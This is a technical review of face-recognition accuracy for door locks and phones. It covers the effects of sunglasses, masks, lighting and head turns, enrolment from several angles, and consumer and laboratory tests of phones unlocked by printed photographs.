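Suppose three people have margins of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. Sunglasses that reduce each margin by 0.19 leave all three positive, and so does blur of the same strength. Together they reduce each margin by 0.38, leaving 0.12, −0.03 and −0.18, so two of the three searches fail. The two effects only add up, but after the first, two of the people have too little margin left to absorb the second. A door's threshold works in the same way, so a lock that copes with sunglasses and with blur in separate tests may still refuse many people when both are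 present.

### How an accessory does harm

An accessory such as sunglasses or a mask can hide facial landmarks that the detector needs, stopping the software before it computes any score. Pararajasingham (2026), in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification*, ran the face matcher SFace on real photographs of people with and without accessories. Detection failed in none of the 15,960 comparisons with bare faces, 48 of the 6,648 with sunglasses and 9 of the 423 with masks.

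If the detector does find the face, it has to estimate where the hidden landmarks are. An error of a few pixels at one eye makes the alignment step rotate or stretch the whole face slightly, which also moves the features that the accessory left visible. Pararajasingham compared SFace with and without landmark alignment, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair:

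| Probe picture | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.999 | 0.869 |
| Sunglasses | 0.944 | 0.778 |
| Mask | 0.940 | 0.841 |

Alignment helped even when dark lenses hid the eyes, so the estimated landmarks were usually good enough. The two versions also cropped the pictures differently, which may explain part of the gap. Norman and colleagues describe only cropping and resizing, not landmark alignment, so poor alignment probably explains little of the loss in their line-ups.

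The accessory also removes information about identity, and how much depends on which parts of the face the matcher uses. Pararajasingham trained one network on whole faces and another on the region around the eyes. The eye network had a higher AUC than the whole-face network with masks (0.922 against 0.885) but a much lower one with sunglasses (0.791 against 0.891). It also did worse on bare faces because it did not use the nose and mouth.

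Faces contain more information than verification needs, but hiding several features can still prevent a match. In *How much of a face is a face*, a study of re-identification with generative AI, verification matched 98.9% of pictures with the eyes hidden. The rate fell to between 47% and 71% with three features hidden, and to 34% with the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth all hidden. Wearing a mask and sunglasses together may therefore reduce the match rate by far more than their separate effects would suggest.

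Zhu and Ma (2026), in *Occlusion-Aware Face Recognition via Adaptive Local Feature Fusion and Identity-Guided Contrastive Learning*, point out that a mask or a pair of sunglasses can produce strong responses in a network, which then become part of the embedding. These features lower the wearer's score if the template shows a bare face, and raise the score of every other mask wearer if the template shows a mask. NIST found that, for all but a couple of algorithms, false match rates were 10 to 100 times higher when both pictures showed masks than when the stored picture was unmasked. The uncovered part of the face can also raise the wrong person's score. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) reports a similarity of up to 0.940 between a masked person and somebody else, because their eyes and eyebrows looked alike.

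### Current matchers with masks, sunglasses and hats

Masks were a serious problem for the face-matching algorithms of 2020. NIST (2020) tested 89 algorithms on 6.2 million images, comparing border-crossing photographs with digitally added masks to unmasked application photographs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre pandemic lowered*, the best algorithm's failure rate rose from about 0.3% to 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time.

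In *Controlled Evaluation of Hybrid Multi-Face Recognition Pipelines for Real-Time Occluded Face Recognition*, Abdullahu, Kadriu and Piangerelli (2026) tested a version of ArcFace on people wearing real accessories and, unlike the line-ups, used a threshold. They enrolled people from bare-faced pictures only, then showed the system 47 of them in sunglasses and 19 in masks. It recognised 96.35% of the sunglasses pictures and 95.14% of the mask pictures, and rejected all the others as unknown rather than giving them a wrong name. At a door, it would refuse about one attempt in 27 with sunglasses and one in 21 with a mask.

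At the threshold that produced those rates, the system also accepted 48 of 1,100 pictures of strangers, or 4.4%, far too many for a front door. A stricter threshold reduced this to 10 but, as usual, led to more refusals of enrolled people. Enrolment was also unusually thorough, with at least 30 bare-faced pictures per person for the sunglasses test and 20 for the mask test. The test pictures came from the same public collection that Pararajasingham used. It contains pictures of public figures, some of whom may have been in the matcher's training data.

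Zhu and Ma compared accessories across several matchers, using digitally added masks, hats and sunglasses:

| Matcher | Mask | Hat | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 88.9% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| CurricularFace | 89.3% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| AdaFace | 90.2% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Zhu and Ma's own | 93.3% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Sunglasses impaired all four matchers more than any other accessory did, and hats impaired three of them the least. The test had 816 pictures of each accessory, whereas Ayop and colleagues had only one user with a head covering at their Malaysian entrance. The absolute figures are a poor guide to how commercial locks perform, because Zhu and Ma trained every matcher on only 9,520 images. They also added artificial noise to the test pictures, so the accessories did not cause all of the errors.

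A face recognition system can have a high AUC and still reject most genuine users at a door. One of Pararajasingham's networks had an AUC of 0.892 with sunglasses, but with a threshold meant to allow 1% false acceptances, it accepted on average only 35 of 277 genuine pairs, or about 13%. A genuine pair that outscores most impostor pairs contributes to a high AUC, but it must outscore nearly all of them to pass a strict threshold.

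### Repairing the picture, the template or the training

Software can try to fill in parts of a face hidden by an accessory or a turned head. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, repeated the line-up test on a larger set of real photographs, where ArcFace was correct 89.5% of the time and FaceNet 73.0%. When they processed the line-up pictures with a generative network that turns faces to the front and removes coverings, accuracy fell to 80.4% for ArcFace and 58.7% for FaceNet. The processing blurred skin texture and made faces more alike, so the results could look better to a human viewer but contain less of the detail that identifies a person.

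Repair did help when the team added a sharpening step and applied both only to pictures that a separate program flagged as likely to fail, raising ArcFace's accuracy to 92.8%. Even before any repair, the right person was among the top two matches 94.7% of the time, so many failures were near misses that a small gain in similarity could reverse. A lock would need the extra program too, because repairing every picture did more harm than good.

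Tian and colleagues added sunglasses to the stored portraits and left the new picture unchanged. Adding them to every portrait recovered between 28% and 38% of the lost margin, depending on the matcher and on whether the people were men or women. Both pictures then show sunglasses, but the method cannot restore the hidden eyes. It is also risky for a door, because NIST's results with masks suggest that the number of strangers in sunglasses who exceed a threshold could rise steeply. Tian and colleagues did not measure that number, only who ranked first.

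Changing the training data looks safer. Tian and colleagues found dark sunglasses in only about 116,000 of the roughly 4 million pictures in a widely used training set. They trained new networks on a smaller set and raised the share of sunglasses pictures from zero to 23%. Errors on faces in sunglasses fell by 43% for women and disappeared for men, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed. The lock's manufacturer would have to make this change, because its owner cannot.

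### Why low light cost nothing

Low light changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point for both networks, if FaceNet's baseline was 75.5%. Yet the entrance that Yaghoubi and colleagues built did not recognise anyone in complete darkness. The simplest explanation is that the computer-generated faces were dim but otherwise clean. A graphics program can darken a scene without adding the faults that a real camera introduces in low light. Norman and colleagues describe no camera noise or motion blur in their low-light pictures, and they do not give the light level in lux.

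The experiment also tested noise, blur, low resolution, compression and altered brightness, and accuracy generally fell as each became more severe. But it tested these separately from the low-light scenes, so the low-light result applies to a face in weak light photographed by a nearly ideal camera.

Even a clean dim picture can make some methods less accurate. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (Pararajasingham, 2026) reports accuracies from 26% to 86% on 50 dark pictures for five older matchers that used hand-designed features. A matcher that looks for distinctive points fell from 78.5% on frontal faces to 26% in the dark. One that records the directions of edges scored 81.5% on frontal faces and 86% in the dark, probably because an edge keeps its direction when the light fades. FaceNet and ArcFace may have learned similarly robust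 features from their training photographs, but the line-up experiment did not examine this.

More recent work has not settled the question. Abdullahu and colleagues show live examples in which ArcFace's confidence remained high in poor light, but they give no counts. A camera on a real porch that lengthens its exposure at dusk will blur anyone who moves, which would matter most for a visitor still wearing sunglasses.

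## A 2026 study of head turns with enrolment from several angles

In the line-ups, rotation impaired FaceNet and ArcFace less than accessories did, but the test grouped turns of 31 degrees with full profiles. A visitor at a door may be talking to a companion or looking down at the handle, so the owner needs to know how far a head can turn before the match fails. It would also help to know whether enrolling people from several sides prevents this. Palmetshofer and colleagues enrolled people in five head directions, then had them repeatedly turn their heads by about 90 degrees.

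### What a turn does to the picture

A typical adult's pupils are about 63 mm apart. When the head turns by a yaw of θ, this distance appears to shrink to 63 × cos θ mm when viewed from a camera in front of the head. The nose sticks out, so a turn also moves it sideways, by its depth multiplied by sin θ. The values in the table are calculated by assuming that the tip of the nose is 30 mm in front of the pupils and ignoring perspective. The far eye is the one turning away from the camera.

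| Yaw | Distance between the eyes | Nose tip to far eye, sideways | Nose tip to near eye, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63 mm | 31 mm | 31 mm |
| 15° | 61 mm | 23 mm | 38 mm |
| 30° | 55 mm | 12 mm | 42 mm |
| 45° | 45 mm | 1 mm | 43 mm |
| 60° | 32 mm | 10 mm beyond it | 42 mm |

A turn of 15 degrees makes the eyes look only 3% narrower, but it moves the nose 8 mm off centre. At about 45 degrees, the nose tip is level with the far eye, the bridge of the nose begins to hide that eye, and the far cheek disappears. The face looks narrower, but vertical distances stay the same.

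A turned head causes trouble at every step of the software. The detector has to find facial landmarks that may be out of sight. In *Towards Pan Shot Face Unlock* (2013), Findling and Mayrhofer tried to unlock phones with pictures taken from all round the head. Recognition worked well enough, but detection was the weak step. *To Frontalize or Not To Frontalize* (2016) tested six combinations of landmark finders and programs that redraw a turned face from the front. All six often failed beyond 40 degrees.

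Alignment cannot undo the narrowing, because it enlarges width and height by the same factor. If it used the eyes alone, it would double the size of a face turned 60 degrees to restore the eye spacing, and the mouth would end up far too low. Using five landmarks produces a compromise that fits none of them exactly. The network then receives a face with half its features missing and the rest out of place, and the embedding moves away from the frontal template by an amount that depends on the network. According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), developers usually make networks tolerant of turns by including turned faces in the training pictures.

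### How far a head can turn before the match fails

*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) measured the effect of head turns in steps of 15 degrees. Each of 65 people had a template averaged from five frontal pictures, and the threshold was set on a separate group of people at a false match rate of 0.1%. All four networks performed well up to 15 degrees. At 45 degrees, the false non-match rate was still 0% for ArcFace and about 6% for two other recent networks, but about 35% for FaceNet. At 90 degrees, it was about 35% for ArcFace and about 60% for one of those two networks. The other failed almost every time beyond 45 degrees.

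The researchers marked the landmarks by hand, so these rates exclude cases in which a detector would have found no face. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) included such cases. At a German test centre, 13 cameras photographed each volunteer simultaneously from different directions, and a commercial matcher compared the frontal picture with each of the others. The study produced 2,476 usable recordings.

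| Camera position | No template made | Score below threshold | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° to either side | 0.04% and 0.20% | 0% | 0.04% and 0.20% |
| 45° to either side | 1.01% and 1.25% | 0% and 0.04% | 1.01% and 1.29% |
| 45° above | 6.38% | 0.93% | 7.31% |
| 45° below | 11.55% | 5.57% | 17.12% |

Most refusals happened because the software could not make a template. Among thousands of pictures of heads turned 45 degrees to the side, only one produced a template that scored too low. These figures are favourable because both pictures in each comparison were taken at the same instant, in studio light, with the same hair and expression.

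Vertical angles matter more for doors than sideways ones, because a visitor can turn to face a lock but can't change its height. If the camera is near the handle, a metre above the ground, and the visitor's face is at 1.6 metres, the camera points up at the face at 50 degrees from half a metre away, slightly worse than the worst position in the table. From a metre and a half away, the angle is 22 degrees. The visitor can also reduce the angle by looking down at the lens.

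### Phone and laptop users who kept turning away

Palmetshofer and colleagues studied continuous authentication, in which a device goes on checking its user's face after it has been unlocked and locks itself if somebody else takes over. Twenty-five volunteers aged 20 to 64 typed on an iPhone 12 Pro and a MacBook Pro for three minutes at a time while the front camera filmed them. There were three conditions:

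- In the baseline, they answered writing prompts in good indoor light.
- For the head turns, they copied phrases in rotation from three sheets, one in front of them and one about 90 degrees to each side.
- For low light, they answered prompts in a darkened room with a single lamp about 90 degrees to one side, which cast strong shadows across the face.

Afterwards, 24 of them recorded 121 five-minute sessions on their own phones over a week, playing games or reading wherever they happened to be.

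The software examines one frame per second and keeps a running trust score, which starts at 1.0. The device locks when trust falls below 0.5. If the frame contains a face, the software mixes its similarity to the enrolled user into the score:

new trust = w × old trust + (1 − w) × similarity, where w = e^(−1/45) ≈ 0.978

A single frame therefore contributes only about 2%. If a frame shows no face, the software multiplies the trust by e^(−1/60), which lowers it by 1.7%. Starting from full trust, a user could leave the picture for 41 seconds before the device locked.

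The team simulated a stranger taking over by joining each volunteer's recording to those of the other 24 in the same condition, with three seconds of black frames between them. They counted a false rejection when the device locked out its own user at least once in a recording, and a false acceptance when it never locked out the stranger in a combined video.

| Device and condition | False rejections | False acceptances | Mean trust in the user | Mean time to lock out a stranger | 90% of lockouts within |
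|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, baseline | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0.86 | 22 s | 28 s |
| Laptop, head turns | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0.80 | 15 s | 23 s |
| Laptop, low light | 2 of 25 | 0% | 0.72 | 10 s | 16 s |
| Phone, baseline | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0.82 | 19 s | 26 s |
| Phone, head turns | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0.78 | 14 s | 22 s |
| Phone, low light | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0.70 | 8 s | 13 s |

Strangers lost access sooner in the harder conditions because trust was already lower when they replaced the enrolled user. The faster loss of access is not evidence that the matcher had become better at spotting them. If a stranger scores 0, trust takes 21 seconds to fall from 0.80 to 0.5, but only 12 seconds from 0.65.

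Everyday use was much harder for the device, which locked out its own user in 27 of the 121 sessions (22.3%). It still stopped every stranger, after 9 seconds on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced false rejections to 10 sessions (8.3%), but strangers then had 20 seconds on average before being stopped. In 21 of the 27 failed sessions, part or all of the user's face was hidden or out of view, for instance behind a hand, food or headwear. The team did not test whether this caused the lockouts.

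### Why a door would do worse

The absence of false rejections with turned heads is weak evidence about door access control, because the volunteers kept looking back at the screen, and each time the trust score recovered. Someone with a trust score of 0.80 who turns away for five seconds, so that the camera finds no face, still has a score of 0.74. A door system has no earlier score to use, so the door stays shut if the visitor is looking 90 degrees to the side during the second or two in which the system decides. It also can't take 8 to 22 seconds to decide whether to admit a stranger.

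Single-frame similarities would be more useful for judging a door system, but the published results are averages of trust. Because trust starts at 1.0 in every recording, these averages are higher than the underlying similarities. If every frame in a three-minute recording gave the same similarity, a mean trust of 0.80 would correspond to a similarity of about 0.74, and 0.72 to about 0.63. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, but the head-turn average combines good frontal frames with poor side views.

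The low-light result carries over better, because the shadows stayed on the face throughout the recording, leaving no well-lit moment in which the system could recover. It also differs from the line-up result, where low light barely affected recognition of clean, computer-generated faces. Both false rejections occurred on the laptop, whose webcam produced visibly noisier pictures than the phone. The noise may explain them, although a difference of two recordings in 25 could easily be chance. Enrolment took place in good light, so none of the 50 stored images resembled a half-lit face.

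Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LFD*, also found that bad lighting did more harm than a turned head. The area under the curve fell from 0.956 for faces looking straight ahead to 0.904 for profiles, but from 0.940 with a lamp in front to 0.830 with a diffuse overhead lamp far to the right. Their camera has a thin patterned mask instead of a lens, so the effects may differ in size on ordinary locks.

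### Fifty images and one score

To enrol, each volunteer used their nose to follow a blue dot round a circle on the screen, once clockwise and once anticlockwise. In each round, the software took five frames each for front, left, right, up and down, for a total of 50 images per device.

The paper gives no angles for these directions, and they may have been small. A phone screen is about 7 cm wide, so someone who points their nose at its edge from 30 cm away has turned their head by only 7 degrees. For a laptop screen 30 cm wide, seen from 60 cm, the turn is 14 degrees. People probably turn further than this, but the enrolment is unlikely to have included anything like the 90-degree turns in the test.

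Each new frame produces 50 similarities, and its score is a percentile of them. The paper sets this percentile to 0.90 and names the percentile function of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. That function uses a scale from 0 to 100, so if the program passed it 0.90 unchanged, it would return the 0.9th percentile, which lies between the lowest and second-lowest similarities. The score would then depend on the two worst-matching images. The paper uses a percentile to reduce the influence of poorly matching images, which only makes sense if it means the 90th percentile, a value just above the sixth-highest similarity.

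With ten images for each direction, the 90th percentile suits a turned head quite well. Someone looking left may match only the ten left-facing images of the 50. The 90th percentile is the sixth-highest similarity, so it will still be high, while the average of all 50 would be low.

### What enrolment from several angles gains

Everyone in the study enrolled in this way, so it offers no comparison with frontal enrolment alone. Several other studies do.

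In *SqueezeFacePoseNet*, Alonso-Fernandez, Barrachina and colleagues (2020) tested a 4.4-megabyte network, small enough for a phone or a lock, on pictures of 368 people. The equal error rate was 1.23% when the network compared frontal with profile pictures, and 0.54% when it compared profile pictures with each other. A stored profile more than halved the errors for a person seen from the side. The equal error rate also counts false matches, so this gain does not come from simply accepting more people.

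In *Efficient aggregation of face embeddings for decentralized face recognition deployments (extended version)*, Hofer, Roland and colleagues (2022) examined how many images are worth storing. People photographed themselves for a few seconds while turning their heads. The team averaged each person's embeddings into one template and measured its distance from ten pictures of the same person in other settings. A smaller distance means a closer match.

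| Images in the template | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| The first image only | 0.699 |
| The best image | 0.571 |
| The best two | 0.370 |
| The best three | 0.315 |
| Every 50th image (2 to 9 per person) | 0.325 |
| All images (117 to 463 per person) | 0.291 |

Enrolling three images gave most of the benefit of enrolling hundreds. For 82% of people, the best three were one frontal view and one profile from each side. The team chose the best images by checking them against the test pictures, which a lock could not do. Taking every 50th image needed no such check and worked almost as well. Variety matters more than number, so 50 images from five directions contain a lot of repetition.

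*VTF900* (2026), a test on ordinary and thermal pictures of 900 people, also supports using several images of each person. For all five networks, comparing a new picture with a template built from all of a person's stored images gave better results on every measure than comparing it with single images.

The largest gains appear in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, whose system begins with one frontal template and adds new ones whenever it recognises somebody. It compared one stored sample with four:

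| Yaw | Right person ranked first, one sample | Right person ranked first, four samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| 15° | 85.6% | 93.2% |
| 30° | 78.4% | 95.1% |
| 45° | 71.2% | 94.5% |
| 60° | 65.8% | 92.8% |

The evidence is weak because the researchers simulated the yaw by altering the embeddings instead of photographing turned heads. Simulated turns do not hide an eye or disrupt face alignment, as real turns can. The results are also hard to reconcile. With four samples, accuracy is higher at 30 degrees than from the front, and the accuracy for a single sample at 45 degrees is given as 71.2% in one place and 59% in another.

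### What the extra templates cost

If a lock uses the highest score from all its stored templates, storing 50 templates for one person could raise a stranger's chance of a match from 0.01% to as much as 0.5%. Storing 50 for each of 20 people could raise it to nearly 10%. The true figures will be much lower because each person's 50 images resemble one another.

Using the 90th percentile of the scores instead of the highest helps prevent a single bad enrolment image from letting a stranger in. Suppose one blurred image scores 0.52 with a stranger and the other 49 score below 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the door would open if the system used the highest score, but stay shut if it used the 90th percentile. The protection is weaker if the stranger resembles the enrolled person from one side. The ten images of that side show nearly the same view, so if one scores too high, the others probably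 do too, and six high scores are enough to open the door.

Averaging the embeddings leaves only one template per person, but a lock that kept its old distance threshold would let in more strangers. On photographs of 2,323 celebrities, Hofer and colleagues found that an averaged template reduced the mean distance to the same person from 0.748 to 0.410 and the mean distance to strangers from 1.958 to 1.622, a drop of about 0.34 in both cases.

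Much of this happens because the average of several embeddings that point in different directions is shorter than the embeddings themselves, which brings it closer to everybody's. Cosine similarity is unaffected by length. The published values look like squared distances between embeddings of length 1. If so, they correspond to a cosine similarity that rises from 0.63 to about 0.77 for the same person, and only from 0.02 to 0.03 for strangers. In that case averaging is worthwhile, provided that the lock uses cosine similarity or sets a new threshold. But the figures for strangers are averages over many people, and the risk at a door comes from the few who score far above the average.

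### A stranger in profile

Turned heads usually cause refusals, but they can also cause a false match. In *Toward Building Safer Smart Homes for the People with Disabilities*, Alam, Mahmud and Yeasin (2020) describe SafeAccess, a system they built to identify people at the entrance and send the resident a message with a name or the word "unknown". Its profiles contained 180 images of 16 people. To enrol a face in the app, the user moves the phone round it from one side to the other, so that the system can recognise the person from different angles.

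SafeAccess did well on frontal faces, with an F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97. In one test picture of three strangers, however, it identified one, who was standing in profile, as a known person. This error would have opened an automatic door. SafeAccess leaves the decision to the resident, so the error alone would not have let anyone in. But the system is meant for people who may be unable to see who is outside, and a message naming a friend would give them a strong reason to open the door.

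Alam and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Their classifier, a support vector machine, may have contributed. It divides the possible faces into regions that belong to known people, so an odd view of a stranger can fall into somebody's region without being close to any stored picture. A similarity threshold guards against this. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* used one, and its false match rates stayed near 0.1% at every angle.

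Those templates were all frontal, however, and the researchers chose them so that a shared pose could not help two pictures match. Enrolment from the side removes that safeguard, because two people in profile share a pose. NIST found that false matches multiplied when both people wore masks, but none of these studies measured whether two profile views have the same effect at a threshold chosen for frontal faces. A manufacturer that stores side views should test the system with strangers in profile before relying on those views.

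### Asking people to look at the camera

A lock can avoid much of the problem by ignoring turned faces. *Multi-Spectral Facial Biometrics in Access Control* (2020) describes a system that uses a depth camera to estimate head position and passes only frontal views to the matcher. This raised the face detection rate by 35% and recognition accuracy by up to 9%. Discarding the hardest pictures improves any score, which accounts for part of such a gain. The time the lock takes to get a picture it will accept matters more to the visitor than these scores.

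A simple lock could estimate yaw without a depth camera by comparing the nose's distance from each eye. The two distances are equal on a frontal face, but in the example above they are 12 mm and 42 mm at 30 degrees. *Person Identification with Visual Summary for a Safe Access* (2019), about another smart-home system, similarly measures upward and downward tilt from the angles of a triangle on the face. It then uses software to redraw extreme views from the front. A door system can instead prompt the person to look up, which produces a real frontal picture.

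Asking people to look at the camera suits doors better than phones in continuous use, because a visitor wants to come in and needs to face the lens only for a moment, while somebody typing has other things to look at. If the lock's matcher is as good as ArcFace, frontal templates already cover turns of up to about 45 degrees. Side views help mainly beyond that, where one eye is hidden and the risk of accepting a stranger is least well known. For most doors, a few templates at moderate angles and a prompt to look at the camera therefore seem better than a large set of profiles.

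The prompt must work for people who cannot see the lens. During enrolment, SafeAccess tells blind users where their face is in the picture and warns them if they move the phone faster than 20 degrees per second. A lock could give similar spoken directions at the door. Some visitors, such as wheelchair users and children, cannot bring their face level with the camera, and asking them to look straight ahead will not change the vertical angle. They should enrol at the lock, in the position from which they will use it, so that their templates include the angle from which the camera will capture them.

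## Printed photographs against phone face unlock

A lock's matcher works best on a frontal, well-lit face. A prompt to look at the camera provides one, but so does a good photograph of an enrolled person. Most published evidence on how often photographs fool face recognition comes from phones, because consumer organisations have tested hundreds of models. Many of these phones rely on an ordinary camera, as the experimental doors did.

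### Why a matcher accepts a print

Training teaches a face matcher to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person taken with different cameras, in different light and sometimes years apart. It can do this only by ignoring whatever varies between them, such as a colour cast, slight blur, weak contrast or compression artefacts.

Photographing a print changes a face in much the same ways. Ink on paper covers a narrower range of brightness than skin in daylight, the printer adds a fine pattern of dots, and the second camera adds some blur. A well-trained network ignores these changes too, and the shapes and spacing of the features it uses survive printing. A single camera records a live face as a flat grid of pixels, so the matcher receives the same kind of input from a live face as from a print.

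A matcher that gives a good print a high score is working correctly, because the print does show the enrolled person. The score doesn't measure whether the face is alive. The matcher also tends to discard evidence that could expose a print, such as the printer's dots, so a separate liveness check has to examine the picture itself.

A low false match rate does not protect a phone against printed photographs. The German blogger alexolma (2026) reports in *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* that Apple's iPhone Duo can unlock with an ordinary front camera instead of Face ID, Apple's depth-sensing system. Apple told the news site Gizmodo that this method is about as accurate as its fingerprint reader, for which it puts the chance of a false authentication at 1 in 50,000, but that it lacks the protections of either Face ID or the fingerprint reader. That figure is the chance that somebody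 else's face or finger will unlock the phone, so a buyer cannot use it to judge how the phone responds to a photograph of its owner.

### Consumer tests from 2019 to 2026

In January 2019 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond published a test of 110 phones, of which 42 unlocked when a tester held up a photograph of the owner. Two large rounds from 2026 give much higher shares:

| Tester and period | Phones tested | Phones opened | Share |
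|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, published January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, August 2022 to May 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, October 2022 to March 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

Consumentenbond released few details of its 2019 method, and news reports disagree about the photographs. The security news site WeLiveSecurity (2019) and the Dutch IT magazine Computable both describe a good photograph. But ZDNet's *Facial recognition doesn’t work as intended on 42 of 110 tested smartphones* said any photograph would do, including one from social media or a security camera. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*, which cites ZDNet, then reported that the testers had used such pictures. News sites seem to have exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, so it is best to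 assume that the 42 phones failed against a good portrait.

The British test is clearer on this point. According to Which?'s May 2023 press release, *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, the laboratory used a standard office printer and plain paper to print photographs of the enrolled user that were not particularly high in resolution. The phones that failed were fooled "easily and repeatedly".

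Most of the 19 phones were cheap or mid-range, but prices ranged from £89.99 to £949.99, both for Motorolas. Price did not reliably predict which phones would resist a photo in 2019 either. Sophos News' *A photo will unlock many Android phones using facial recognition* (2019) reports that a $1,000 Sony failed, while a Motorola at less than a third of the price passed. NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026) reports that the failures in the latest Dutch round include a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra at €1,250. Only Apple and Google had secure face unlock on every phone that Consumentenbond tested.

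Google's success matters for door locks because its recent phones have no depth sensor. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, which covers the latest round of Which? tests, says the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 resisted printed photographs because they apply machine learning to a flat picture. An ordinary camera can therefore stop prints of the quality used in the test, if the maker adds a capable liveness check.

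### Why the shares do not form a trend

The organisations did not test comparable sets of phones, so the trend from the top of the table to the bottom does not show that phones have become much easier to fool.

According to WeLiveSecurity, Consumentenbond's 2019 count treated versions of one model that differed in storage or number of SIM cards as separate phones, so a single design could add several failures or several passes. Some models were sold only in countries such as the United States or Brazil. The Dutch figure for 2026 covers only phones still on sale, and three brands, Motorola, Oppo and Redmi, account for 53 of the 92 failures. If these brands release more models, the share of phones that fail rises even if no individual phone gets worse.

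The mix of cheap and expensive phones in a test also affects the overall failure rate. Suppose photographs unlock 80% of cheap phones and 20% of expensive ones. The failure rate would be 50% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 68% in a test with four cheap phones for every expensive one, even though the rate for each type is unchanged.

The yearly series from Which? is the best basis for a comparison over time because one organisation produced it. Speight reports that 53% of phones failed in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Speight calls these changes a 35% jump and a 13% improvement, but those figures are relative. The share rose by 19 percentage points and then fell by 9. Judging by the total of 208 phones, Which? probably tests about 60 a year, so the 9-point fall could easily be chance. The 19-point rise is harder to attribute to chance, but phones from one maker often share software,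 so 60 models provide fewer than 60 independent results.

A phone brand's past results are a poor guide to how its newer models will perform. Among Samsung's most expensive phones, the Galaxy S9 resisted the photograph in the 2019 test, the S25 range failed in Which? testing, and the S26 range passed. A lock buyer should likewise look for a test of the exact model and software version.

These figures are shares of phone models, whereas an APCER is a share of attempts. A phone that opens once in twenty tries and one that opens every time may both count as failures. The published accounts don't give the number of tries or enrolled people per phone, so some phones that passed might have failed with another person's face.

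### How phone makers answered

Most makers defended face unlock as a convenience. In 2023, Axworthy reported in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* that Samsung called its fingerprint reader the strongest method and Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern. Vivo warned users during setup that similar-looking people or objects might unlock the phone. HMD Global, which sold the Nokia phones, had found no problems in its own tests with printed pictures. Its result illustrates ISO/IEC's warning that error rates from one set of artefacts do not carry over to another.

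The replies in 2026 were similar. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* quotes Fairphone's explanation that its phone has a Class 1 biometric, the weakest of Google's three Android classes. A Class 3 system may accept at most 7% of spoofing attempts, while a Class 1 system may accept 20% or more. Android therefore lets a Class 1 system unlock the screen, but not approve a payment or open a banking app.

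OnePlus said users must read a statement about the risks before they turn on face unlock. The statement says an object or a similar-looking person will rarely deceive the phone, which is hard to reconcile with a phone that unlocks for a printed photograph in a laboratory. Which? judged that 27 models from Motorola and OnePlus lacked an adequate warning, which it defines as a prominent notice during setup that a photograph could unlock the phone. Xiaomi gave such a notice on 26 vulnerable models.

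A clear warning lets people choose another method, but it doesn't make the phone any harder to open. Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, argues that phones should have good facial recognition or none. Drimble's *Inspectie* (2026) reports that a Dutch inspectorate took a similar position in July 2026, telling manufacturers that they could not just warn of the risk in the manual and had to take suitable measures.

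Which? also compares its results with a voluntary European standard that, it says, allows a flat-image system to be fooled no more than once in 50,000 tries. That number looks more like a false match rate for strangers than a limit for photographs. By the Rule of 3, a laboratory would need about 150,000 independent attempts with prints, all unsuccessful, to show that a phone met it, whereas Android's 7% limit is practical to test.

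### Are better matchers easier to fool?

Phones combine matching with whatever liveness check the maker has added, so tests on them cannot show how the matcher alone responds. *Deeply Vulnerable* (Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2017) tested five matchers with three public collections of attacks, which contain recordings of printed photographs and of pictures and videos on screens. FaceNet, LightCNN and VGG-Face were neural networks. ROC-SDK was a commercial product whose maker kept its design secret. The fifth, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), was an older method that describes small patches of the face with hand-designed features.

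The team set each threshold on one group of people and measured the errors on another. It used two settings, one where the two matching error rates were equal and a stricter one meant to give an FMR of 0.1%. With the three collections combined, the results were:

| Matcher | FNMR, equal-error threshold | Attacks accepted | FNMR, stricter threshold | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
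| LightCNN | 1.4% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face | 2.0% | 97.0% | 3.8% | 92.7% |
| ROC-SDK | 4.8% | 87.8% | 6.7% | 84.5% |
| ISV | 4.7% | 94.4% | 45.0% | 36.1% |

The matchers accepted printed photographs about as often as they accepted the whole set of attacks. Depending on the collection, the neural networks accepted 91% to 100% of the photographs, and the other two matchers accepted 81% to 96%.

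Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers are more vulnerable. FaceNet, the most accurate, accepted the most attacks, but the other four matchers fit this pattern less well. At the equal-error threshold, ISV was the least accurate of the five and wrongly accepted 9.9% of strangers, but it accepted more attacks than ROC-SDK. LightCNN and VGG-Face had the same average error rate, 1.2%, but LightCNN's attack acceptance rate was nearly three percentage points higher. ROC-SDK failed to make a template from some images, possibly because it rejects poor pictures. These failures may partly explain its lower attack acceptance rate.

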